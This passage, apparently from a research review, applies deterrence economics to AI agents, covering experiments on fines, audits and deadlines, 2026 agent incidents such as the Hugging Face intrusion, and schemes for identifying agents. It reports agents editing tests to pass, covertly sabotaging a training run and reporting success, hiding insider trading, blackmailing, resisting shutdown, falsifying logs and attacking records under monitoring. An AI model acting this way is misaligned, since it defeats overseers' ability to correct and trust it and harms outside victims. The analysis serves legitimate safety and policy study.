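In one variation, some of these agents seem to have followed an emphasis on cost without calculating the expected fine. Okamoto and colleagues gave Penny a policy from the company's board that came close to stating Becker's condition. It made cost the top priority and told departments to count fines as a cost, but not to let fines override savings where the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying. With the large fine, the certified supplier is the right choice under this policy whenever the chance of an audit is above one in three, because the expected fine then exceeds the $2,400 saving. The note described an audit as "likely". Yet nine of the twelve models chose a certified supplier in fewer than half of the trials, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 never did.

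Deadlines had an even broader effect. When the note included the regulation with the small fine and the employee added that the certified suppliers would take too long to deliver this order, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. Becker's condition can explain this, because a deadline makes the lawful alternative worse and so raises b, while the expected fine stays at about $480. When Okamoto and colleagues then instructed Penny to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, and no other model rose above 45%. If a regulator bases a fine on the usual savings from breaking the rule, the fine will be too small whenever the user is in a hurry.

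The simplest way to raise compliance was to mention a recent fine. In some trials, the employee said that the company's Austin office had just been fined for a similar order. With the small fine in the note, this raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast, from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 38% to 100% in Kimi K2.5. Compliance barely changed in GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall.

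A calculating agent should also raise its estimate of p when it hears of a fine, but hardly by this much. The Austin office had paid $4,800, twice the fine in the note. Even if Penny assumed a fine that large, the expected fine would exceed the saving only if p were above 0.5, and one case is weak evidence for moving from "unlikely" to better than even. The models may be reacting to a vivid example. For a regulator, this suggests that publicising a few penalties could deter some agents more than the true odds would justify. The reverse message, that the Austin office had broken the rule and escaped an audit, had a smaller effect, which was statistically reliable in only two models.

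### An auditor but no stated penalty

The prospect of detection alone can change behaviour, at least in some models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven models, most of them newer than Penny's, on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A program that followed the specification therefore couldn't pass every test, but the instructions said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or made its program pass the faulty test. In half of the runs, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every file change. This put the chance of detection close to 1, but the instructions mentioned no penalty.

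Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. The auditor cut cheating from 97% to 75% of runs in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% in Kimi K3. It made no significant difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus, which cheated in roughly two-thirds of runs either way. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. These comparisons between models are exploratory. Ozer and Nti's preregistered test pooled five of the models, and the overall fall in cheating wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

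The reasons models gave for obeying were a poor guide to what would deter them. Ozer and Nti also gave the models written dilemmas and asked them to imagine having human impulses. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes gave the risk of being caught or of harming their standing as their main reason for refusing a shortcut, while GPT-5.6 never did. Yet of these three, only GPT-5.6 cheated less when an auditor was watching. With the auditor watching, the share of cheating runs in which the model considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one run, Qwen edited the test file and reasoned that a human auditor should understand why the fix was necessary.

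A single instruction worked better than the auditor. When Ozer and Nti told the agents to put the specification before the tests, and added that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, no model cheated in 280 runs. Without the instruction, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of comparable runs. Ozer and Nti credit the clear rule, which contradicts Becker's condition if the rule worked without changing the agents' incentives. But the instruction also let agents succeed by reporting the conflict. An agent with that option gains little by cheating, so b is close to zero and a tiny expected penalty is enough to deter it. An operator can often make such a change much more easily than a regulator can raise p.

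### Hiding the act instead of giving it up

An agent can also respond to the chance of being caught by concealing what it does. In an early example, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its manager to perform. Okamoto and colleagues recount that it made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasoning from the manager. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt reduced this deception but didn't eliminate it.

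In a more recent case, an agent chose its method partly to avoid discovery. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory whose staff had overruled its objections to a training run. The model reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team, who would probably restart it. Instead, it secretly replaced a data file so that the run would finish without having its intended effect, then reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 trials. The other eleven models did so in only one of their 220 combined trials, although several often intervened openly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates don't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

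Penny was far more open. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96% of 6,743 rule-breaking recommendations mentioned the regulation or its enforcement. But Penny wrote to an employee of the company that would save the money, not to the state auditor. This openness raises p only if somebody outside the company can read the messages or somebody inside has a reason to object.

### Would the agents behave the same way outside a test?

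All of these results come from tests, and a model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem for experiments on deterrence because it can change both p and s without the researchers knowing. A model that suspects a test may assume that somebody is reading everything it does, so p is high even if it has been told that the chance of an audit is zero. That would make a stated probability look less effective than it is. The model may instead conclude that the company, the fine and the victims don't exist, so there is no real penalty or gain.

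*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested this by telling the models that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Claude Opus 4 behaved almost as it had at baseline, and DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved somewhat less. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell as much as it had when it was told an audit was likely. Sonnet 4 may therefore have responded to the audit warning partly because it took a likely audit as a sign that it was being tested. This explanation is much less plausible for Opus 4, because telling it about the test barely changed its behaviour.

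That result seems to conflict with an earlier one. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. The model blackmailed far more often when it concluded that the situation was real, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. But the two experiments measure different things. In the later one, the model was told the same thing in every run. Anthropic compared runs in which the model had reached different conclusions by itself, and whatever led it to a conclusion may also have affected its decision to blackmail.

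AI agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention any suspicion, but they warn that this can't rule out suspicion it left unstated. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce suspicion by setting their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat, which probably helps, although nobody can be sure how much.

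Results can also go out of date. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. If a newer model never blackmails anyone in these tests, researchers can't use them to find out whether a higher chance of an audit would deter it. They would need a scenario in which it still misbehaves.

### From stated odds to experienced ones

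In these experiments, the agent reads about its chance of being caught. An agent at work would more often have to infer that chance from what happens to it and to others, which is hard when the chance is low. If p is 0.04, an agent that commits 20 harmful acts has a 44% chance (0.96^20) of receiving no penalty, and so of having no experience to suggest that penalties exist. If agents pooled their records, there would still be a 13% chance of no penalties in 50 acts. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks learns nothing from its own record or the pooled one.

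During training, a model can experience the actual chance of being caught, as in the game between solver and auditor that Agarwal and colleagues designed. For an agent already in use, the closest substitute in these experiments is the news of the Austin office's fine. It suggests that reports of actual cases could supply some of the experience that a single agent lacks, although the news was only a sentence in a prompt.

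Stating the odds also works only as long as the agent believes them. An operator could write into every system prompt that 95% of harmful acts lead to an audit, but an agent that can search the web or read its company's records may discover that the true rate is lower. It might then discount accurate warnings too.

In a market, unlike in a prompt, the company chooses which model to use. The company also bears the loss from a fine, while Penny loses nothing. Across all three wordings and every level of fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. If p × s is below b for the company, it profits by using a less compliant model or by telling a more compliant one that the rule is optional. GPT-OSS-120B obeyed the command in every trial when the note mentioned no fine, but it never chose a certified supplier when the note said instead that following the rule wasn't mandatory.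 An agent's willingness to obey without a penalty therefore offers limited protection unless its operator also has a reason to preserve it.

These experiments also tested chances of being caught that may be much higher than those an agent faces in practice. The lowest audit probability above zero in *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* was 0.05, and Okamoto and colleagues took even an "unlikely" audit to mean a probability of about 0.2. If only one harmful act in a thousand leads to a penalty, a truthful warning would state a probability of 0.001, a fiftieth of 0.05. Such a warning might have no effect, or it might, like Penny's small fine, make a forbidden act seem worth the penalty.

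## How often are harms by AI agents noticed and traced, and how soon?

Nobody knows yet what probability of sanction, p, a truthful warning should state. The closest thing to evidence is a small number of incidents from 2026 in which AI agents got into other people's systems or otherwise harmed outsiders. Their dates show how long people took to notice and trace these harms, but estimating p would also require counting the harms that nobody noticed.

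### Six incidents and their dates

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and from *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of 18 incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, which appears in the table, is a government body that tests advanced models. Transluce is an independent research laboratory.

| Incident | Harmful acts | Who noticed | How it was traced | Made public |
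|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | By 12 February | The victim | The anonymous operator came forward | 12 February |
| Probes of three public data providers | 25 May to 21 June | Transluce, in public web records | Targets, tactics and timing linked two of them to OpenAI's agents | By September |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI saw early signs in late May; Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by 13 July | The two companies compared evidence on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
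| Three incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests | Before 30 July | Anthropic | Test transcripts | 30 July |
| A fourth incident in the same tests | Before 9 September | Anthropic, in a later review | Test transcripts | 9 September |
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests | 25 to 28 July | The institute, and people the agents contacted | The institute's own records | 4 August |

Only the blog post, which attacked a maintainer who had rejected the agent's code, came from an agent in ordinary use. The other agents were in training or testing, often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model got into a real security company's database. Anthropic found three such incidents in its first scan of the transcripts but missed a fourth.

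### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the culprit

The Hugging Face intrusion is by far the best documented of the six. OpenAI had three warnings before it began. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software repository and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the repository. They took the repository offline, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

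Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly but could not say who was behind it. Its security software linked the first signs to a single attack, Lemieux and Abouzeid report, but rated the alert too low to call out staff. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, but did not know which model.

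On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert went off about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. On 20 July, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

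Attribution therefore depended partly on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July, that alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI, but only OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done and why.

Nine days passed between the first break-in and the attribution, which was too long to penalise these agents while they were still working. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it identified. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped using the main model involved. That could affect later agents or OpenAI itself, but it could not hinder a task that had ended two weeks earlier.

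Lemieux and Abouzeid date the intrusion to 10 to 12 July, whereas OpenAI dates it to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's detailed log supports its dates. It shows that agents found working credentials on 10 July, first obtained internal data early on 11 July, and were still copying files on 13 July. OpenAI's report also describes an earlier trespass on 13 May, when an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI wrote the report because of a far larger attack, without which the public might never have heard of the trespass.

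### One figure with a denominator

Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that the UK AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' hacking safeguards switched off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two across its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs produced none.

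In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The 8% is an estimate of how often agents misbehave under these conditions, not of how often anyone catches them. Estimating the latter would require knowing how many unsanctioned actions the institute missed. We can also learn little from it about detection elsewhere, because the institute set the tasks and recorded the agents at work, while the maintainer saw only messages from what appeared to be several people.

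### Knowing who did it without knowing why

Lemieux and Abouzeid rate each incident for confidence that an AI agent did it and, separately, for confidence in the explanation of why. Of the 16 entries covering their 18 incidents, 13 are rated high for confidence about who acted, but only one, an academic experiment on price collusion, is rated high for confidence about why.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but accounts of their purpose differ. Hugging Face, which could only infer the purpose from outside, concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and had guessed that it might host the solutions (summary quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues read roughly 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI models and found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they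 could trick it.

The two explanations overlap. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites the review's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought a solution or records of other attempts. Hugging Face was therefore right about a common motive, but it could not see that even more agents were interested in the scorer.

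Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents, but not its view of which models had acted. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

Under strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was at fault, knowing who acted may be enough to decide who should pay. But the penalty needed to deter the act depends on the gain, b, that the agent expects. OpenAI's agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores. A regulator who calculated b from the actual benefit would conclude that even the smallest penalty would have been enough, although hundreds of agents thought the attack worthwhile.

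### Why these incidents can't give an estimate of p

The probability of sanction is the number of harmful acts that end in a penalty divided by the number of all harmful acts. No list of known incidents can provide the second number, because a harm that nobody can trace to an AI agent will usually look like ordinary hacking or human error and never be listed as an AI incident. For the same reason, the share of harms traced in the ratings above (13 of 16) is not a reliable estimate of the share traced among all harms.

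How laboratories monitor agents also affects which acts they find. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a monitor at OpenAI that covered 20% of samples from a training run. The monitor took six weeks to detect a model that was writing itself instructions to conceal its mistakes. If such a monitor picks samples at random, it has a 20% chance of covering an act that occurs once. If the act occurs in ten samples, the chance of covering at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Known incidents will therefore overrepresent repeated acts, even if isolated acts do more damage.

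Any count of known incidents soon goes out of date because later searches keep finding more. Transluce's work moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. In September, OpenAI said that reviewing its logs would take months and that it had been notifying dozens of third parties.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside its definition. Outside reviewers depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood review, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what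 they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions in drafting the report.

Victims have much less evidence to work with. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 attack events, but according to The Record, it complained that the safety filters of leading AI models blocked its attempts to analyse them. It also could not see the agents' written reasoning or their messages to one another. Its first accounts needed corrections. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that on 30 July Hugging Face clarified that the people who maintain the hacking test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. Without such corrections, somebody who did nothing wrong could be penalised.

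A laboratory's logs can also be wrong. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record of a command differ from what happened. Their evidence is more specific than OpenAI's and includes a command whose recorded output was plainly false. The falsifications they found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at human investigators, but they could not rule out subtler ones they had missed.

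Two independent searches of the same logs could give a rough estimate of how many harmful acts each search misses. Suppose a laboratory finds 30 harmful acts and an outside team finds 20, with 10 acts on both lists. The outside team found a third of the acts that the laboratory found. If it also found a third of all the acts, there were about 60. The two searches together found 40 of them and missed 20. This estimate is too low if some acts are hard for both teams to find. It also covers only whether acts are noticed, which is the first step towards a penalty.

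Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their own data were by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could do this because OpenAI gave them both the messages and the transcripts. Nobody has both kinds of record for the harms agents may be causing elsewhere.

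### When agents expect a check and attack anyway

Even without an estimate of p, the Hugging Face case offers some evidence of how agents respond when they expect to be checked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They hesitated to use these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them.

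Graber models the decision to attack as a mean field game. This is a mathematical model of a large number of similar players, each of whom responds to the state of the whole group and not to particular individuals. In Graber's model, no agent attacks unless

π > η / (η + ψ + εaM).

The terms are:

- π is the probability, in the agents' view, that the grader checks how they got their answers.
- η is the perceived hazard of attacking, the closest counterpart here to the agent's own estimate of p × s.
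- ψ measures how far a single attacker can alter the record that the grader would check.
- εaM measures how far the group can alter that record. M is the largest number of agents present at once, and ε and a together determine how much each of them adds.

If the hazard η is 1, ψ is 1 and εaM is 3, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1 + 3), or 0.2, so agents that put the chance of a check at 0.3 may attack. If η doubles to 2, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1 + 3), or about 0.33, and the same agents hold back. The threshold less than doubles because η is also in the denominator.

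Raising the hazard has much less effect when agents are nearly sure of a check. With the same ψ and εaM, an agent that puts π at 0.9 holds back only if η is at least 36. It may be easier to stop the agents from working together, which reduces εaM to zero. The threshold then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with η still at 1, a larger increase than doubling the hazard produced.

In this model, an agent is more likely to attack the records if it believes its answers will be checked. This need not contradict Becker, because the model involves two kinds of detection. A check on answers (π) gives the agent a reason to tamper with the evidence, which the chance of being caught tampering (η) weakens. An operator who announces stricter checks on answers without protecting the records may therefore encourage attacks on them.

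Lemieux and Abouzeid find no sign in the 2026 incidents that agents anticipated a sanction in the way classical deterrence theory requires. The disqualification that agents expected comes close to such a sanction. It discouraged them from submitting answers they hadn't earned, which would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but many attacked another company, Hugging Face, instead. This resembles Stigler's thief, who faces the same penalty however much he takes. An agent that expected to fail its task anyway had little more to lose by breaking into Hugging Face. Many of the tasks were also impossible to complete honestly, so agents had little to gain by acting lawfully.

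Graber's formula also depends on the hazard, η, as agents perceive it. If agents see others attack without consequences, they have reason to lower their estimate of η. In the example above, a fall from 1 to 0.25 would cut the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.06. A threat can therefore lose its effect unless agents see some real cases of detection. OpenAI's responders removed the agents' first message board in early July, but the agents built another on 8 July, and nobody at OpenAI interrupted the attack that followed.

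Graber acknowledges the model's limits. It is a single worked example, and he revised it in stages because the first version did not fit the data. Under the formula, no agent below the threshold attacks, but an agent above it may not attack either. The model also takes the agents' arrival on the message board as given, although they went there in large part because of the impossible tasks.

More importantly, the model covers the several hundred agents that responded to discoveries, but not the dozen or so that made them. Graber concludes that those discoveries drove the attack, since each one lowered the level of belief at which attacking was worthwhile. If a discovery raises ψ from 1 to 5 in the example, the threshold drops from 0.2 to about 0.11, and an agent whose π stays at 0.15 is now above it. This would explain how most of the board could join within a day, but it doesn't explain when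 the discoveries came or show whether a greater perceived hazard would have stopped the few agents that made them.

The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that some agents were following instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Graber wants to test whether such assignments made agents attack earlier or more often, but the published data don't show which agents received them.

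## Which agent did it, when agents can copy, merge and vanish?

The Hugging Face attack was traced to OpenAI, but about 700 agents had taken part, and many had stopped running before anyone could penalise them. A court can penalise OpenAI if it knows only that the agents were OpenAI's, but to penalise an agent, somebody has to decide which of the 700 did the harm, whether several of them count as one agent, and whether anything is left to penalise.

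### Why agents are harder to tell apart than people

People can't easily change their faces, fingerprints or social ties, so a penalty stays attached to the person who received it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls this difficulty "identity friction" and points out that AI agents lack it. A penalised agent could copy itself and take new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm can close it and reopen under another name.

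A developer stores a trained model as a very large set of numbers, called weights. Every time someone starts the model, a new instance runs from the same weights. Two instances with identical weights can therefore work on opposing tasks, while instances of rival companies' models can work together on one. An instance can also start sub-agents, give each a part of the job and end within minutes.

Arbel and colleagues add that an agent can change piece by piece. If its operator updates the weights, then the instructions, then the memory, there may be no clear point at which it became a new agent. A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions and the whole conversation so far. Nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour, but two instances with different goals may behave alike.

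### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues split the question "which AI did it?" into two. Thin identity links an act to the human behind it, which is necessary for penalizing an operator or developer. Banks similarly check who their customers are so that investigators can trace a suspicious payment to a person. Thick identity links the act to the lasting set of goals that produced it, whether those goals belong to one instance, a hundred copies or a mixed team. Penalizing the agent itself requires thick identity.

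Their example of why thick identity matters involves identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, no penalty on Anna will deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two agents and penalise Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty has done, and may transfer her property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter them then, the law must treat them as one agent and penalise both.

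An AI model may or may not care whether its copies survive. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the computer held the model's only copy, which would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care, in the behavioural sense, about their copies. If so, deleting one copy while others survive would be a mild penalty. The result is only suggestive, since the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more dramatic.

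### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. A human registers the company and discloses who owns it. The company receives a unique number and can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. The owner gives a managing agent a private digital key. Whoever holds this key can act for the company and spend its money.
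3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One may inspect network settings without changing them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. Anyone dealing with the company checks the agent's digital signature and permissions against a public register. They don't need to know whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's.
5. The law treats every act signed with the company's credentials as the company's own. The company can't plead that a sub-agent exceeded its instructions.
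6. After a harm, investigators follow the signature back through the permissions to the company and its owner. A court can take damages from the company's assets.

The last step supplies thin identity. The owner normally risks only their stake in the company, but courts could make the owner pay from other property if the company had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to discover the agents' goals. A company's managing agent needs the company's money and computing power to pursue its goal, so it has a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine one instance of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first controls the company, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy plane tickets. If a manager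 shares control carelessly, other agents will spend the company's resources until the company can no longer pay for the computing power they run on. The companies that survive should be those whose agents work toward the same goal, and such a company will respond to a fine.

One objection is that a hostile AI could behave well until it was powerful enough not to, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that a lawful way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive to the AI, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reasons to help stop it. They also rely on their earlier point that a court can seize what an AI holds openly. These replies are strongest for an AI that shows its intentions early. A court may be unable to seize the assets of one that has waited until it can resist.

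Another objection is that successful A-corps would leave AI agents in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the profits of automation in any case, perhaps a few technology companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They also answer the objection that A-corps treat software as a person, arguing that deterrence requires only goal-directed behaviour.

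They list single catastrophic harms and criminals who switch identities among the challenges to their scheme, but their replies to objections cover neither. On identity switching, they remark only that registering and funding each new company has a cost. That cost matters because the most a company's agents can lose is what the company holds plus the cost of replacing it. Suppose a company holds 1,500 and its agents could set up a replacement for 500. They can lose at most 2,000, so if the probability of sanction is 0.04, the expected penalty is at most 80, and a harmful act that gains 100 is still profitable. Weeding out bad companies over time also doesn't prevent a catastrophe that is a company's first serious failure.

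The signatures also cover only acts that require an agent to show its credentials. Renting a server requires them but breaking into one doesn't, so a break-in would leave no signature. Investigators could still trace it to an A-corp if the agent had signed for the tools or computing power it used.

The owner's interests can also conflict with the scheme, because an owner could withdraw the profits and leave the agents with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner would instead let productive agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Leibo and colleagues worry more about agents with no owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives the person who set it up. They draw on maritime law for these cases, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when nobody can reach its owner.

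### What happens when the penalty falls on the wrong agent

Penalising the innocent weakens deterrence, as Stigler noted, and a simple model shows by how much. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, trace it to the economist Png, writing in 1986. Let p₁ be the chance of a penalty for an agent that commits a harmful act, and p₀ the chance for one that doesn't. The first agent can expect b − p₁ × s, and the second can expect −p₀ × s. The agent therefore refrains when

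s × (p₁ − p₀) > b.

Suppose a company's servers often slow down for innocent reasons, and investigators tend to blame whichever agent was using them at the time. An agent that overloads the servers has a 0.30 chance of a penalty, and one that doesn't has a 0.25 chance. Overloading raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.05, so to deter overloading, the penalty must be more than twenty times the agent's gain. For a gain of 100, the penalty must exceed 2,000. If investigators never blamed an innocent agent, about 333 would be enough.

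At a penalty of 2,000, an agent that behaves perfectly still loses 500 on average. An operator who earns less than that from the agent's lawful work will stop using it. Raising the penalty can therefore restore the incentive to behave but also drive out useful agents.

In this model, missing a culprit and penalising an innocent weaken deterrence equally, so lowering p₁ by 0.05 has the same effect as raising p₀ by 0.05. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* concludes that a judge who cared only about deterrence should be indifferent between the two errors. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that this holds only for people who are risk-neutral. For people who dislike risk, wrongful penalties weaken deterrence more than missed ones, and more still if they feel losses more keenly than gains. It is unclear whether risk aversion or loss aversion applies to AI agents.

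Investigators may mistake one agent for another. Suppose ten identical agents share a server. When one of them does harm, investigators can't tell which, and in 30% of cases they penalise one of the ten at random. The culprit's chance of a penalty for its own act is therefore 0.03. It may also be penalised for what the other nine do, but that risk is the same however it behaves, so it cancels out of p₁ − p₀, the amount by which doing harm raises an agent's chance of a penalty. To outweigh a gain of 100, the penalty must exceed about 3,333 (100 ÷ 0.03).

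But if the ten agents share one goal, and a penalty on any of them sets that goal back by the full amount, the relevant chance is 0.30 again and a penalty of 334 is enough. Penalizing the wrong copy then deters just as well. Whether investigators need to tell copies apart depends on the copies' goals, as it did with Anna and Betty.

### Identifiers that agents carry

The simplest technical aid is an identifier that an agent shows to those it deals with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each instance, such as a single chat session, along with information that others can look up. An investigator could then find out whom to contact about an incident. Arbel and colleagues say this solves only the thin problem, because it identifies an instance and those responsible for it but doesn't show which instances share a goal.

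Identifiers work only if operators cooperate, and the operators who cause the most trouble have the least reason to do so. Some of the people and businesses that deal with agents won't ask for identification, because they are breaking the law themselves or would rather not know. Accident victims have no chance to ask, because they never chose to deal with the agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them, at least in areas such as finance and health care.

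Leibo and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require the companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to any agent without valid credentials or with a penalty on record. This could work because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. A register could record which agent created which, and new agents from a penalised operator could start on probation, so that an agent couldn't escape a penalty by copying itself. The credentials would have to be non-transferable. Otherwise, they warn, poor people might sell their proof of being human to AI agents trying to avoid sanctions.

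### Marker text that leads back to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs nothing from the operator and relies on the records of the company that hosts the model. It addresses a problem that Hugging Face faced in July. The victim can see what the agent does and the host can see which account is using the model, but neither can connect the two. To connect them, an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive text where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks hosts to search their logs around that time. A host that finds the text can identify the session and the account behind it.

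An unusual reference code in a message is enough to trace an agent whose operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they inserted into a conversation and every code they planted in a server's response during a hacking exercise. Where the code is placed on a web page matters, because ordinary processing can remove it before the model reads the page. Even when another language model first extracted the page's content, the eight markers they report in most detail survived more than 60% of the time.

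A hostile operator can destroy an exact code by altering incoming text. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood and topic or a web page's purpose and layout. The authority secretly draws several properties from a long list and writes them into the text. A classifier at the host then looks for sessions that contain most of them. Removing this information should make the agent worse at its job, because the agent needs it.

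These are the shares of marked sessions that the method found when it used five properties, along with the share of unmarked sessions that it matched by mistake:

| Setting | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

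General rewording did little to weaken detection except in conversations. An operator who knew the list of possible properties and targeted them evaded detection there much more often, with the method finding fewer than one in five marked conversations. With nine properties it still found 84.7%, and the rewriting also removed about a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. In the hacking exercises, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs. Chocron and colleagues measured these losses with different numbers of properties from those in the table, so they aren't the losses that came with the evasion shown there.

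An operator could also discard every input that might be marked. At a strict setting for conversations, this discarded 84% of the unmarked inputs, which would make most agents useless for honest or dishonest work.

Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many innocent customers, because a host may be running thousands of sessions at once. At that strict setting, the method found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others. If 10,000 other conversations were under way, it would wrongly match about 20. By Png's formula, these errors barely affect deterrence, since 0.79 − 0.002 is 0.788. But a host that suspended every matching account would penalise about 20 innocent customers for each culprit. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for human review.

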